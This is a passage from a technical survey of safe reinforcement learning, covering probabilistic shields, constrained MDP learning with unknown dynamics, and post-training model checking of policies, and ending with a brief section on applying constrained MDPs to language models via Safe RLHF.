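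The proof that ProSh can reach the best possible reward covers only deterministic environments, in the limit where the critic's error goes to zero. The five-state model shows how ProSh can lose reward when outcomes are random. Its agent assigns budgets to actions, not to next states, so every possible next state receives its estimated minimal cost plus the same surplus. With λ = 0.5 written as an expected cost, s₁ and s₂ each get a budget of 0.5, and the agent earns 3.5. It cannot move the whole budget to s₁ and earn 5, as it could under the model-based shield. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli suggest that a future version could learn where risk is most worthwhile and divide the surplus accordingly.

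The ProSh experiments used simulated robots in six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three runs of each algorithm. They compared ProSh with CPO, the related method FOCOPS, two Lagrangian learners (one with the PID update of Stooke and colleagues), and PPO trained with the Sauté wrapper.

| Task | Cost budget | Cost of ProSh during training | Reward compared with other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah running | 10 | Always within budget | Similar to the PID learner, higher than CPO, FOCOPS and Sauté |
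| Hopper | 10 | Always within budget | Sauté also safe, with the highest reward |
| Point robot circling | 10 | Within budget after a few steps | Higher than Sauté, the only other safe method |
| Car circling | 10 | Within budget after a few steps | Higher than Sauté; CPO and FOCOPS slightly higher but unsafe |
| Point robot to goal | 5 | Within budget on average, but not in every run | Lower than CPO and FOCOPS, which overspent |
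| Car to goal | 5 | Within budget on average, but not reliably | Slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS, which overspent |

Sauté stayed within the budget on all six tasks but earned almost no reward on the two goal tasks. Having to keep every run within the budget probably makes it hard to cross a field of hazards. ProSh has the advantage there because it can exceed the budget on an occasional run if the average stays low.

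This comparison is fairer than the one with the model-based shield because no method had a model, but it still has weaknesses. ProSh had learning rates chosen for each task, while the competitors ran with the default settings of a public software library. Three runs per algorithm also give only a rough estimate of how often a method exceeds its budget. ProSh exceeded its budget at first on the two circling tasks, which fits the theory, because the shield can't enforce the budget reliably until the critic has learned what is dangerous.

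## When the transition probabilities are unknown

A model checker needs the transition probabilities to compute minimal risk, and a solver needs them for the CMDP's linear program. If they are unknown, they must be estimated from data, and every estimate has an error. Shield designers usually plan for the least favourable probabilities that fit the data. CMDP researchers tend to use optimistic estimates of rewards so that the agent tries new actions, but their algorithms differ in what they assume about costs.

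### How much data one probability takes

Suppose an action causes a collision with unknown probability p. We try it n times and use the share of collisions as our estimate. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of trials that keeps the estimate within ε of p, except with probability δ:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with confidence 0.999 (δ = 0.001), we need about 38,000 trials. Halving the error to 0.005 raises the number to about 152,000, while reducing δ to one in a million raises it only to about 73,000.

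A guarantee for a whole model holds only if every interval contains the true probability, so the designer divides the allowed error probability δ among the intervals. A grid of 625 cells, with four moves per cell and three possible outcomes per move, has 7,500 probabilities. Keeping the total chance of an error at 0.001 takes about 83,000 samples per state-action pair, or 207 million in total.

Hoeffding's inequality is inefficient for rare events because it has to hold for every value of p. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the count. If an action causes no collision in 757 trials, the interval's upper end is below 0.01 at confidence 0.999, so the designer needs about a fiftieth of the data that Hoeffding's inequality requires. This reduction depends on the true probability being well below 0.01, since otherwise the sample will probably include some collisions.

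### From intervals to a guarantee

With an interval for each probability, the model becomes a robust MDP. Its minimal risk assumes the worst distribution that fits the intervals:

β(s) = 1 if s is bad, and otherwise β(s) = minₐ max_P Σₛ′ P(s′)·β(s′)

Here P ranges over the distributions allowed for s and a. To find the worst distribution, the tool gives every next state the lowest probability in its interval, then assigns the remaining probability to the riskiest states, up to their upper limits.

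In the doorway example, where the robot can wait or take a detour, suppose the data determine each probability only to within 0.02. In the worst case, a waiting robot collides with probability 0.12 instead of 0.1 at each step, and gets through with probability 0.08 instead of 0.1. Its eventual risk is then 0.6 instead of 0.5, because it faces these worse odds at every step. The risk of the detour rises only from 0.4 to 0.42, so the robot should take the detour, and the designer can guarantee any threshold of 0.42 or higher.

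This gives a PAC guarantee. With confidence 1 − δ, the true model lies within the intervals, and a policy that meets the threshold for every model in the intervals also meets it for the true one. The confidence refers to the sampling of the data, so a designer with a misleading sample may deploy a policy that fails in most of its runs. With λ = 0.01 and a confidence of 0.95, the overall chance that a run fails could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95·0.01 = 0.0595. Even λ = 0 would only lower this bound to 0.05, so it makes sense to raise the confidence first, especially as this takes little extra data.

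### Sampling a simulator first

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to the risk budget. The method samples every state-action pair in a simulator, builds Clopper–Pearson intervals for the transition probabilities and computes an upper bound on the worst-case minimal risk. PPO then trains inside a shield that requires the average budget of the next states to be at most q for every distribution in the intervals.

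In the example with two risky points and λ = 0.2, suppose the first risky action fails with a probability between 0.08 and 0.12, and all the other probabilities are known exactly. The action then needs a budget of 0.12·1 + 0.88·0.1 = 0.208, which is slightly above λ. The agent can therefore take it with probability 0.93 at most. If the failure probability were known to be 0.1, the agent could take the action every time.

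The paper proves that every policy the shield permits meets the threshold in every model within the intervals. If the risk bound is exact, the shield also permits every policy that is safe in all those models. As the data accumulate, the best reward under the shield approaches the best safe reward in the true model. The paper also bounds the remaining gap. For undiscounted rewards, this bound depends on how long a run can stay undecided, and the general formula for that time grows exponentially with the number of states, so the bound is of little use for deciding how much data to collect.

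Samples alone can never prove that a transition is impossible. The designer must also know either which transitions exist (the model's graph) or a minimum probability that every existing transition exceeds. If that minimum is 0.01 and an action led to the same state in each of 757 trials, the designer can conclude with confidence 0.999 that it has no other outcome. If the minimum is 0.0001, the same conclusion takes about 76,000 trials.

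The experiments used two versions each of media streaming, the colour-bomb grid and Pac-Man, with an overall confidence of 0.95 and between 10 and 20,000 samples per pair. With few samples, the intervals for a slippery version of Pac-Man were too wide for any shield to meet the threshold. With more samples, the robust shields met the threshold in every environment, and their rewards rose towards those of a shield built from the true probabilities. A shield built from point estimates often earned more reward, but frequently failed to meet the threshold at small and moderate sample sizes.

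The measured safety rates are weak evidence because each evaluation used only 15 episodes and each experiment had only three training runs. A policy that fails in 5 per cent of episodes has a 46 per cent chance of completing 15 without a failure. The case for the robust shield therefore depends on its proof, though the plain shield's failures do show that the intervals matter in practice.

The data requirement is large even for small problems. The earlier media-streaming example had 462 states and two download rates, so 20,000 samples per state-action pair would come to about 18 million. PPO trained on that example for only 25,000 steps. Collecting that many samples may be acceptable in a fast simulator but is infeasible on a physical robot.

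### Using a log of past behaviour

Sometimes the only data are records of an existing controller. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from such records. They assume that the designer knows the transition graph and which states are unsafe, and they use Hoeffding's inequality to compute intervals for the transition probabilities. The shield allows an action if the worst-case probability of a later violation is below a limit θ, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

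The theorem guarantees, with the chosen confidence, that each allowed action meets this limit in the true model. But like the δ-shield, this shield does not account for risks the agent has already taken, as Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge. The failure probability of a whole run can therefore exceed θ.

One approach combines the shield with SPIBB, which improves on the logged policy only where there is enough data. If an action occurs in the log no more than a few times in some state, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action in that state. The shielded version first removes the old policy's unsafe actions and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones.

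Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks. Shielding helped most when the log was short, and the shielded and unshielded versions reached similar rewards with enough data. On Pac-Man, the largest benchmark, the worst 1 per cent of the shielded results were better than the average unshielded result at every log size.

The statistical guarantee probably doesn't explain these gains. The Pac-Man model has about 118,000 states and four actions, so the total error probability of 0.1 has to be divided among at least 472,000 intervals. By the paper's formula, a state-action pair then needs about 800 visits before its interval narrows to ±0.1, and about 80,000 for ±0.01, the size of the limit θ used there. With a short log, often no action will meet the limit, and the shield then allows the actions closest to it. The theorem assumes that some action always meets the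 limit. The gains more likely come from the graph and the list of unsafe states, which the unshielded methods don't use.

### Updating the shield during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* deals with a harder case, in which the agent has only the graph, with no log and no simulator that can start from any chosen state. The agent runs Q-learning under a cautious initial shield, counts the transitions, and uses the counts to recompute the intervals and the shield every 1,000 episodes.

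A cautious shield can hinder its own improvement because it blocks untested actions as well as those known to be dangerous. The agent then never tries the untested actions, so their intervals stay wide. In one environment where an aircraft must avoid another plane, the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often. The intervals along that route narrowed, which made it look safer than unexplored alternatives, and the shield later forced the agent to stay on it.

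In 5 per cent of steps, the agent explores by picking any action at random, even one the shield forbids. Without this exception, it missed better routes in two of the five environments. But the exception leaves about five steps unprotected in a 100-step episode. The default way of computing intervals also has no PAC guarantee, so the method's safety has been measured but not proved. Hoeffding intervals were also tested, but they sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

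The measurements are careful, however. The researchers repeated each run 100 times and computed the final policies' failure probabilities by model checking on the true model. The table shows how the result varied with the number of steps the shield looked ahead, with θ = 0.05. In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between two roads of 100 steps, one safe and the other more rewarding. In the gravity environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in.

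| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe runs | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With a short lookahead, the agent stayed on the dangerous road, while with a long one it lost most of the reward near the gravity well. In the aircraft environment, 8.3 per cent of runs were unsafe at the default setting of 100 steps. The rate can exceed 5 per cent because θ does not limit the risk of a whole run here either.

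### Learned dynamics and safety critics

All these methods store a table of states, but *RECREG*, which has a fixed risk allowance for each step, has versions with and without one. Its backup policy learns to minimise the probability of failure. In the model-based version, the agent estimates the transition probabilities as it goes and uses them to compute the risk of a proposed action over the next H steps. The theory assumes that H steps are enough to detect any action that is too dangerous.

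An error of η in each next-state distribution can change the failure probability over H steps by at most H·η, so longer horizons need more accurate estimates. *RECREG* proves that the shield meets the threshold with high probability once the agent has visited every state-action pair on the order of (H/ε′)²·|S| times, multiplied by a logarithm. Here |S| is the number of states and ε′ is smaller than the allowance for one step. With 100 states, H = 10 and λ = 0.01 spread evenly over 100 steps, this is more than 10¹² visits per pair. The theorem does not guarantee safety while the agent is making those visits.

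In the experiments, the model-based and model-free versions reached the required safety probability in almost all the small environments, with far less data than the theorem requires. The exceptions were mainly the larger ones. PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO were less consistent and often earned less reward. These results come from the last 100 episodes of training, so they describe safety after learning.

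For images and continuous states, *RECREG* uses DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that trains a neural network to predict how a compact description of the world will change. Before the agent acts, the shield simulates many possible futures inside this network and counts how many contain a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli used the same idea in approximate model-based shielding in 2023. Simulating more futures gives a more precise estimate of the failure probability under the network's predictions, but it doesn't show whether those predictions are right. The proofs apply here only if the learned dynamics are accurate enough, which a user cannot normally check.

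The evidence for these two methods on images is therefore experimental. One test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. The submarine was required to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. *RECREG* earned more reward than approximate model-based shielding and an augmented Lagrangian learner, and had a low rate of violations. These results are averages over five training runs.

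Other methods learn the risk directly, as ProSh does with its estimate of future cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict whether a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, will end safely. On one map, an agent that learned this network during training had 83 per cent fewer violations than a Lagrangian learner. The shield makes unsafe manoeuvres less likely but does not enforce a stated threshold.

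### Learning a CMDP by optimism

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) presents OptCMDP, an algorithm that uses the intervals in the opposite way from a robust shield. Before each episode, it solves an enlarged linear program to find the policy and model that together give the highest expected reward within the budget, choosing from all policies and all models that fit the data. The agent then runs that policy in the real environment.

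Suppose the robot with three routes discovers a fourth, D, which earns 5 and has an unknown cost between 0 and 10. The budget is κ = 2, and the true cost of D is 3. OptCMDP plans with the lowest plausible cost, initially 0, so it takes D every time and exceeds the budget. As data from each trip raises the lowest plausible cost towards 3, the agent uses D less, until it splits its trips equally between D and B, which costs 1 on average.

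Efroni and colleagues add up the excess over the budget across all episodes of this process, without subtracting anything for episodes that stay below the budget, and prove that the sum is at most of order √K after K episodes. The average excess per episode is therefore at most of order 1/√K. The algorithm assumes that a feasible policy exists but needs no other prior knowledge about safety.

The bound takes many episodes to become useful. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it grows as S·√(A·H⁴·K) for S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the average excess is at most about 1,414/√K. If each step costs at most 1, an episode costs at most 10, so the bound excludes nothing for the first 20,000 episodes. It guarantees an average excess below 0.1 only after about 200 million episodes.

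Efroni and colleagues also analysed Lagrangian learners, but could prove only a weaker bound for them, in which episodes under the budget cancel those over it. For example, the learner that cycled through routes C, B and B with κ = 2 has excesses of 2, −1 and −1, which sum to zero. If only the positive excesses are counted, the total grows by 2 every cycle.

### Pessimism about costs

An agent that must never exceed the budget has to assume the worst about costs and start with a policy that is already safe. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the designer supplies this policy and knows its expected cost, which must be strictly below the budget.

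In the example with route D, the baseline could be route B. A pessimistic agent assumes that D has its highest plausible cost, 10. It can then take D with probability 1/9 and stay within the budget of 2 in expectation even if D does cost 10, because 1·(8/9) + 10·(1/9) = 2. As the highest plausible cost falls towards 3, the share of trips on D rises towards one half. Both algorithms approach the same policy, but early on OptCMDP exceeds the budget, while DOPE gives up reward to stay within it.

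DOPE adds a penalty to each action's estimated cost, and the penalty shrinks as the agent gains experience with that action. To stop the penalty from discouraging all exploration, the algorithm also adds a reward bonus to actions it has seldom tried and assumes the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data. Bura and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy used during learning stays within the budget in expectation, while the total reward lost is of order √K. The bound on lost reward is inversely proportional to the gap between the budget and the baseline's cost, so it is large when the baseline uses nearly the whole budget and leaves little for exploration.

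The worst-case formulas are again very cautious. One example is a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, a million episodes and δ = 0.01. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, its penalty is still about 2.2 after 10,000 visits at a given time step, although the actual cost of a step is never more than 1.

An earlier algorithm, OptPess-LP, had a similar guarantee, but when Bura and colleagues implemented it, it kept returning to the baseline for long periods. DOPE performed much better in their simulations, which suggests that the additional optimism is useful, though they also developed DOPE.

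AlwaysSafe, by Simão and colleagues, gets its safe starting policy from a safety abstraction. If the cost depends on only a few features of the state and the designer knows how those features change, a planner can find a safe policy before learning starts. AlwaysSafe then combines OptCMDP's optimism with a tighter constraint, set by a rule of thumb. According to Bura and colleagues, AlwaysSafe avoids violations but has no bound on the reward lost during learning, and its performance varied in their comparison.

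For continuous problems, *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates a policy without learning a model and aims to keep each new policy safe. In simulations with a simple moving point and a wheeled robot, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the policies were unsafe with 10 episodes per update, and none were unsafe with 400. On the same tasks, CPO also stayed safe but earned less reward, while a Lagrangian method had significant safety violations.

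### What has to be known in advance

No algorithm can be safe from the first step without any information about which actions are safe. The methods differ in where this information comes from and in what happens while they collect data.

| Method | What the designer must supply | Violations while gathering data | Proved guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust shield | Samples of every state-action pair, plus the graph or a minimum transition probability | Harmless in a simulator | Threshold for whole runs, with the chosen confidence |
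| Shield from a log | The log, the graph and the unsafe states | Those of the old controller | Limit on the risk of each action, ignoring earlier risks |
| Adaptive shield | The graph | Yes | None with the default intervals |
| *RECREG*, model-based | A horizon within which danger shows | Possible until every pair has enough visits | Threshold after those visits |
| OptCMDP | Only that some feasible policy exists | Yes, with a total of order √K | Bounds on total violation and lost reward |
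| AlwaysSafe | A safety abstraction | None | Expected cost within budget |
| DOPE | A safe baseline and its expected cost | None, with high probability | Expected cost within budget, bounded loss of reward |

The robust shield seems to offer the most, but it moves the dangerous part of learning into a simulator. A designer without a simulator needs another source of data on risky actions. A cautious controller's log isn't enough, because it contains few or no examples of the actions the controller avoided. Every learning episode counts for OptCMDP and DOPE, so a comparison that ignores the robust shield's sampling phase would be unfair to them.

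Both approaches can use the idea behind DOPE. Suppose a baseline fails in 0.2 per cent of runs, the threshold is 1 per cent, and the agent cannot rule out that a new action always fails. It can still try the action in 0.8 per cent of runs without exceeding the threshold. At that rate, it would need about 94,000 runs to collect the 757 trials that could show the action's risk to be below 1 per cent. The agent can speed this up by trying the action more often as evidence of its safety grows. A risk budget permits this mixture of baseline and new action, so a shield could explore in the same way without having to be switched off in 5 per cent of steps.

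### When the environment changes or the state omits something

These guarantees assume that all samples of a state-action pair come from the same distribution. If a hospital replaces its floor, 38,000 trials on the old floor give a narrow interval around the wrong value. An agent that uses only its latest 1,000 trials can adapt sooner, but its interval at confidence 0.999 widens to about ±0.06. A robust shield covers changes that stay within its intervals, because the worst-case calculation lets the probabilities vary from step to step. A designer who expects some drift can therefore widen the intervals in advance and accept a lower reward.

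A missing state variable is harder to notice. Suppose the floor is wet on one day in ten. The robot slips with probability 0.5 at each corner on a wet floor and never on a dry one, and a run fails if it slips at both of two corners. The model doesn't record whether the floor is wet, so data from many days give a slip probability of 0.05 at each corner. The model checker multiplies the two probabilities and returns a failure probability of 0.0025. The true probability is 0.1·0.5² = 0.025, ten times as high, because both slips happen on the same wet days. With λ = 0.01, the policy passes the check even though its true failure probability is above the threshold.

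More data would only narrow the intervals around 0.05. OptCMDP and DOPE would have the same error because they also build runs from separate estimates of each step. A Lagrangian learner that measures the cost of complete runs would record failures in about 2.5 per cent of them, provided that the runs cover enough different days. Detecting a rare failure this way takes many more runs, but the measurements include the effects of anything the modeller left out.

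## Checking a policy after it has been trained

A designer can also train a policy with any learning algorithm, including one for CMDPs, and then use a model checker to test the finished policy against the threshold. This test is especially important for CMDP algorithms, because their policies may delay a failure rather than prevent it, or may exceed the cost limit if training stops at the wrong moment.

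### From a policy to a Markov chain

Fixing the policy π turns the MDP into a Markov chain with transition probabilities

P_π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

Once a policy is fixed, the failure probability of a state is the average of the failure probabilities of its next states, weighted by how likely each one is, and there is no minimum over actions to compute. This also holds for randomised policies, which CMDP algorithms often need. Suppose the robot at the doorway tosses a fair coin at each step to decide between waiting and the detour. Its failure probability x satisfies x = ½·(0.1 + 0.8x) + ½·0.4, so x ≈ 0.417, and the policy meets a threshold of 0.45.

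The same chain can be used to check properties that played no part in training. In the game Orchard, Volk and colleagues took the policy with the best chance of winning and computed a 0.773 probability that it collects all the cherries before the raven arrives, compared with 0.912 for a policy aimed only at collecting the cherries.

### Building only the states the policy reaches

When a trained policy is checked, the model checker can skip every state the policy never reaches. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that connects reinforcement learning to the model checker Storm in this way. Starting from the initial state, the tool queries the policy for an action, adds only the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. It treats the policy as a black box, so it works with neural networks of any size or type.

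| Environment | States in full model | States under the policy | Transitions in full model | Transitions under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 | 89,506 | 377 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118.6 million | 29.3 million |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 359.8 million | 89.2 million |

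The reduction in model size depends on how much of the environment the policy controls. A trained taxi keeps to a few routes, but in the collision task on a 10 × 10 grid, the chain still contains all 100³ combinations of positions for the agent and two obstacles. There the tool mainly saves transitions, because it follows only one action per state. This was enough to check the grid on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, whereas Storm had run out of memory on the full model. Building the chain took 52 minutes and checking it took less than four. The 12 × 12 grid failed even with the policy fixed.

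The checker computes a failure probability for every state it builds, which helps locate a fault. On a slippery frozen lake, where a move goes as intended only a third of the time, an agent controlled by a trained network fell into the water with probability 0.18. Gross and colleagues traced the danger to one square where the agent could slip sideways. After that slip, its chance of reaching the goal dropped to 0.76.

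The tool can also test how a policy would perform on worse hardware. For example, if a taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool allows the taxi, at each of these levels, to take any action the policy would choose at any of the three. Storm then computes the best and worst cases for the resulting permissive policy.

A policy can pass such a check and still be a poor choice. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) describes a trained policy with the highest survival probability possible in a model built from about 17,000 intensive-care records. Further analysis showed that the policy relied mostly on the doses already given and much less on the patient's changing condition. This works in the model, but Gross warns that it may not work for patients outside the data.

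### Neural policies in continuous state spaces

A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a tool cannot list every state. Many verifiers for neural networks therefore examine one decision at a time. They can prove, for example, that a network never selects "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, for any sensor error up to a given size. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls these verifiers the most mature tools in the field. It also points out that a policy can behave acceptably at each step and still fail over a long run as errors accumulate.

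Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, bound the failure probability of whole runs, up to a fixed number of steps. They group the states into regions and proceed as follows:

1. For each region, a mixed-integer program finds the lowest and highest output of the network for each action. The tool converts these into an interval for the probability of that action.
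2. If an interval is wider than a chosen limit, the tool splits the region and computes the intervals again.
3. For each action, the tool computes a new region that contains every state the action could lead to, and continues from there.

The result is an interval MDP, a kind of robust MDP. It still contains choices because the tool can't determine which part of a region the run is in. Bacci and Parker prove that taking the worst choice and the worst probabilities throughout gives an upper bound on the true failure probability.

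Suppose that in one region the policy accelerates with probability between 0.1 and 0.3 and otherwise brakes. Accelerating may cause a crash, and after braking the probability of a later failure is at most 0.05. The tool's upper bound on the probability of failure is then 0.3·1 + 0.7·0.05 = 0.335. If the tool splits off the part of the region where the policy accelerates with probability at most 0.2, the bound for that part falls to 0.24. Both calculations still count every acceleration as a crash, because a region counts as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe.

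The paper's formula for the highest probability of an action contains an error, probably a misprint. It should combine that action's highest output with the lowest outputs x of the other actions, but it has 1 − x in place of x. For two actions whose outputs are always 0, the printed formula gives an upper bound of 0.27, although the true probability is 0.5. Anyone who reimplements the method should correct the formula.

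Bacci and Parker trained small networks with PPO on three tasks. A paddle has to keep a ball bouncing, a car must not run into the one ahead, and a controller has to keep a pendulum close enough to upright to recover. The table shows some of their results. "Reuse" means the tool saved time by absorbing new regions into larger ones it had already visited.

| Task | Steps | Shape of regions | Widest interval allowed | Reuse | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
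|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, few starting states | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Ball, many starting states | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 0.006 | 91 |
| | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 |
| Car | 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| | 7 | Octagons | 0.5 | No | 0.12 | 52 |
| | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | No | 0.057 | 69 |

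A bound of 0 proves that the ball keeps bouncing for 20 steps from every starting state considered, but a high bound proves little. On the car task, the bound ranged from 0.031 to 0.62 depending on the tool's settings, so a designer with a threshold of 0.05 would have rejected the policy under most of them.

The horizons are also very short. They were typically the longest the tool could handle in three hours, and the only randomness came from the policy. Marzari and colleagues describe the same difficulty in related methods, where the overestimate grows with each step.

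### Sampling runs instead of solving the model

Statistical model checking avoids these limits on size by running the policy many times and counting failures. It needs only a simulator, and the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of states. If a policy fails with probability p, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim p < 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence, the designer needs 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes 2,995 failure-free runs. Claiming p < 0.000001 with the same confidence takes about 3 million failure-free runs.

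If any of the 2,995 runs fails, the test does not support the claim. A designer who wants to tolerate one failure has to plan about 4,740 runs from the start, because adding runs after an unlucky result until the test passes would make the stated confidence false. A confidence sequence lets the designer look at the results after every run. It is a series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, all contain the true failure probability. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies this idea to MDPs.

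*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) defines a procedure as sound if its confidence intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level requires. The common interval based on the normal distribution does not meet this standard for rare events. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the interval for the failure probability contains only zero, even though those runs don't prove that failure is impossible.

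Bayesian model checking starts from a prior belief about the probability of a safe run and updates it after each run. With a uniform prior, s safe runs and v failures give a Beta(s + 1, v + 1) distribution for that probability. The confidence that the policy meets the safety requirement is the share of this distribution above the required probability. With the same prior, it takes 2,994 runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below 0.001.

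The two kinds of confidence nevertheless mean different things. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, update the distribution after every run and stop as soon as the confidence in either verdict reaches a target such as 98 per cent. They intend this to limit wrong verdicts to 2 per cent. That limit holds on average over policies drawn from the prior, but a policy just short of the requirement can pass far more than 2 per cent of the time, because a lucky streak at any point can end the test with a pass.

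### Using the confidence to guide training

Belzner and Wirsing also use this confidence during training. Their algorithm makes 20 slightly altered copies of the policy network, runs each for one episode and moves the network's parameters towards the copies that did well. The score combines reward and cost as

w · reward − (1 − w) · cost, with w = max(0, c − c_req) / (1 − c_req)

where c is the current confidence and c_req the required one. With c_req = 0.98, a confidence of 0.97 makes the learner reduce only the cost, while 0.99 gives reward and cost equal weight. The weight plays the role of a Lagrange multiplier, but depends on how certain the learner is that it meets the threshold.

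In one experiment, an agent had to closely follow a randomly moving particle. One version allowed at most one collision per episode and another allowed at most four, and at least 85 per cent of episodes had to stay within the limit. The agent ended slightly above 85 per cent. A variant that used the plain share of safe episodes instead of the confidence was more cautious than necessary and earned less reward. Separate tests of the current policy every 1,000 episodes showed rising confidence, though some policies still broke the requirement. In a second task, an agent crossed a small grid with a moving obstacle. The policies easily exceeded the required 90 per cent because the fastest route also left the least time for a collision.

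The estimate used in training is flawed, as Belzner and Wirsing acknowledge, because it pools episodes from many different policies. If 10,000 safe episodes come first and the policy then starts failing half the time, after 1,000 more episodes 95 per cent of the pooled episodes are still safe, and the calculated confidence that the policy meets an 85 per cent requirement is close to 1. Only the separate test of a fixed policy gives valid evidence. The method also has no proof of convergence.

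### Learning from counterexamples

When a model fails a check, a model checker can produce a counterexample, a small part of the model that by itself makes failure more likely than the threshold allows. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, use counterexamples as practice environments. The agent starts with no model and explores while a Bayesian test monitors its failures. If the failure rate is probably above λ, exploration stops and the algorithm does the following:

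1. It builds a coarse model from the recorded runs, drawing boxes around the unsafe states found so far.
2. It computes several small counterexamples in this model, each time excluding some actions used in earlier ones.
3. The agent practises inside them, replaying recorded transitions, and gets a penalty for reaching an unsafe state. This lowers its estimates for the actions that led there.

The agent then returns to the real environment, where no action is forbidden. The table gives the share of safe behaviour during exploration, averaged over ten runs. The baseline is Q-learning on the first two tasks and its neural version, DQN, on the others.

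| Task | Required | Baseline | With counterexamples | Reward, baseline | Reward, with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete grid | 80% | 29.9% | 57.2% | 0.924 | 0.99 |
| Frozen lake | 65% | 33.9% | 44.3% | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Continuous grid | 80% | 54.8% | 68.7% | 0.753 | 0.78 |
| Mars rover | 80% | 68.1% | 77.5% | 0.947 | 0.86 |

Violations fell by about 29 per cent on average, with reductions ranging from 16 per cent on the frozen lake to 39 per cent on the discrete grid. Ji and Filieri give the average reduction as 40.3 per cent, but in their own figures that is the average relative increase in the safety rate. The same correction lowers the reduction relative to an earlier method, which adjusts rewards to encourage safe behaviour, from 29.1 per cent to about 19 per cent.

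The improvement is still substantial for an agent that starts with no safety information, and it takes little computation. Finding a counterexample took less than four seconds on average. But the agent has to fail before it has anything to practise on, and all the averages are below the required rate because they include those early failures.

### When a policy fails the check

If a policy fails the check, the designer can tighten the budget and train again, add a shield, or mix the rejected policy with an older, safer one. The failure doesn't show whether a safe policy exists. That depends on the minimal risk over all policies, which may be impossible to compute because the full model is too large.

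When the test is statistical, repeated training and testing makes it more likely that an unsafe policy passes by chance. Suppose a designer tests 20 policies at 95 per cent confidence and deploys one that passes. If all 20 are just above the permitted failure probability, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. Keeping that chance to 5 per cent takes about 5,990 failure-free runs per policy instead of 2,995. An exact check of the model does not have this problem, however many policies the designer tries.

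A check at the end also cannot prevent harm during training, which takes a safeguard such as a risk budget.

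## Use with language models and software agents

Researchers who train language models to avoid harmful text have mostly used constrained Markov decision processes. Probabilistic model checking appears mainly in monitors for software agents, which are programs in which a language model uses tools such as email or a file system.

Language models suit constrained MDPs (CMDPs) better than model checking, largely for practical reasons. Text generation is an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the CMDP a natural formulation of the problem. The transitions are known exactly, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so no model checker can list the states. Model checkers also can't label the harmful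 states, because nobody has a formula for "harmful". A Lagrangian CMDP learner needs only a reward and a cost for each text it samples, and neural networks can supply both.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) models text generation as a Markov chain that the PRISM model checker can analyze. This is possible because a checker can explore a chain without building all of it.

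### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that score higher. A single score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately on each, and to label a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model C, which should score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below zero.

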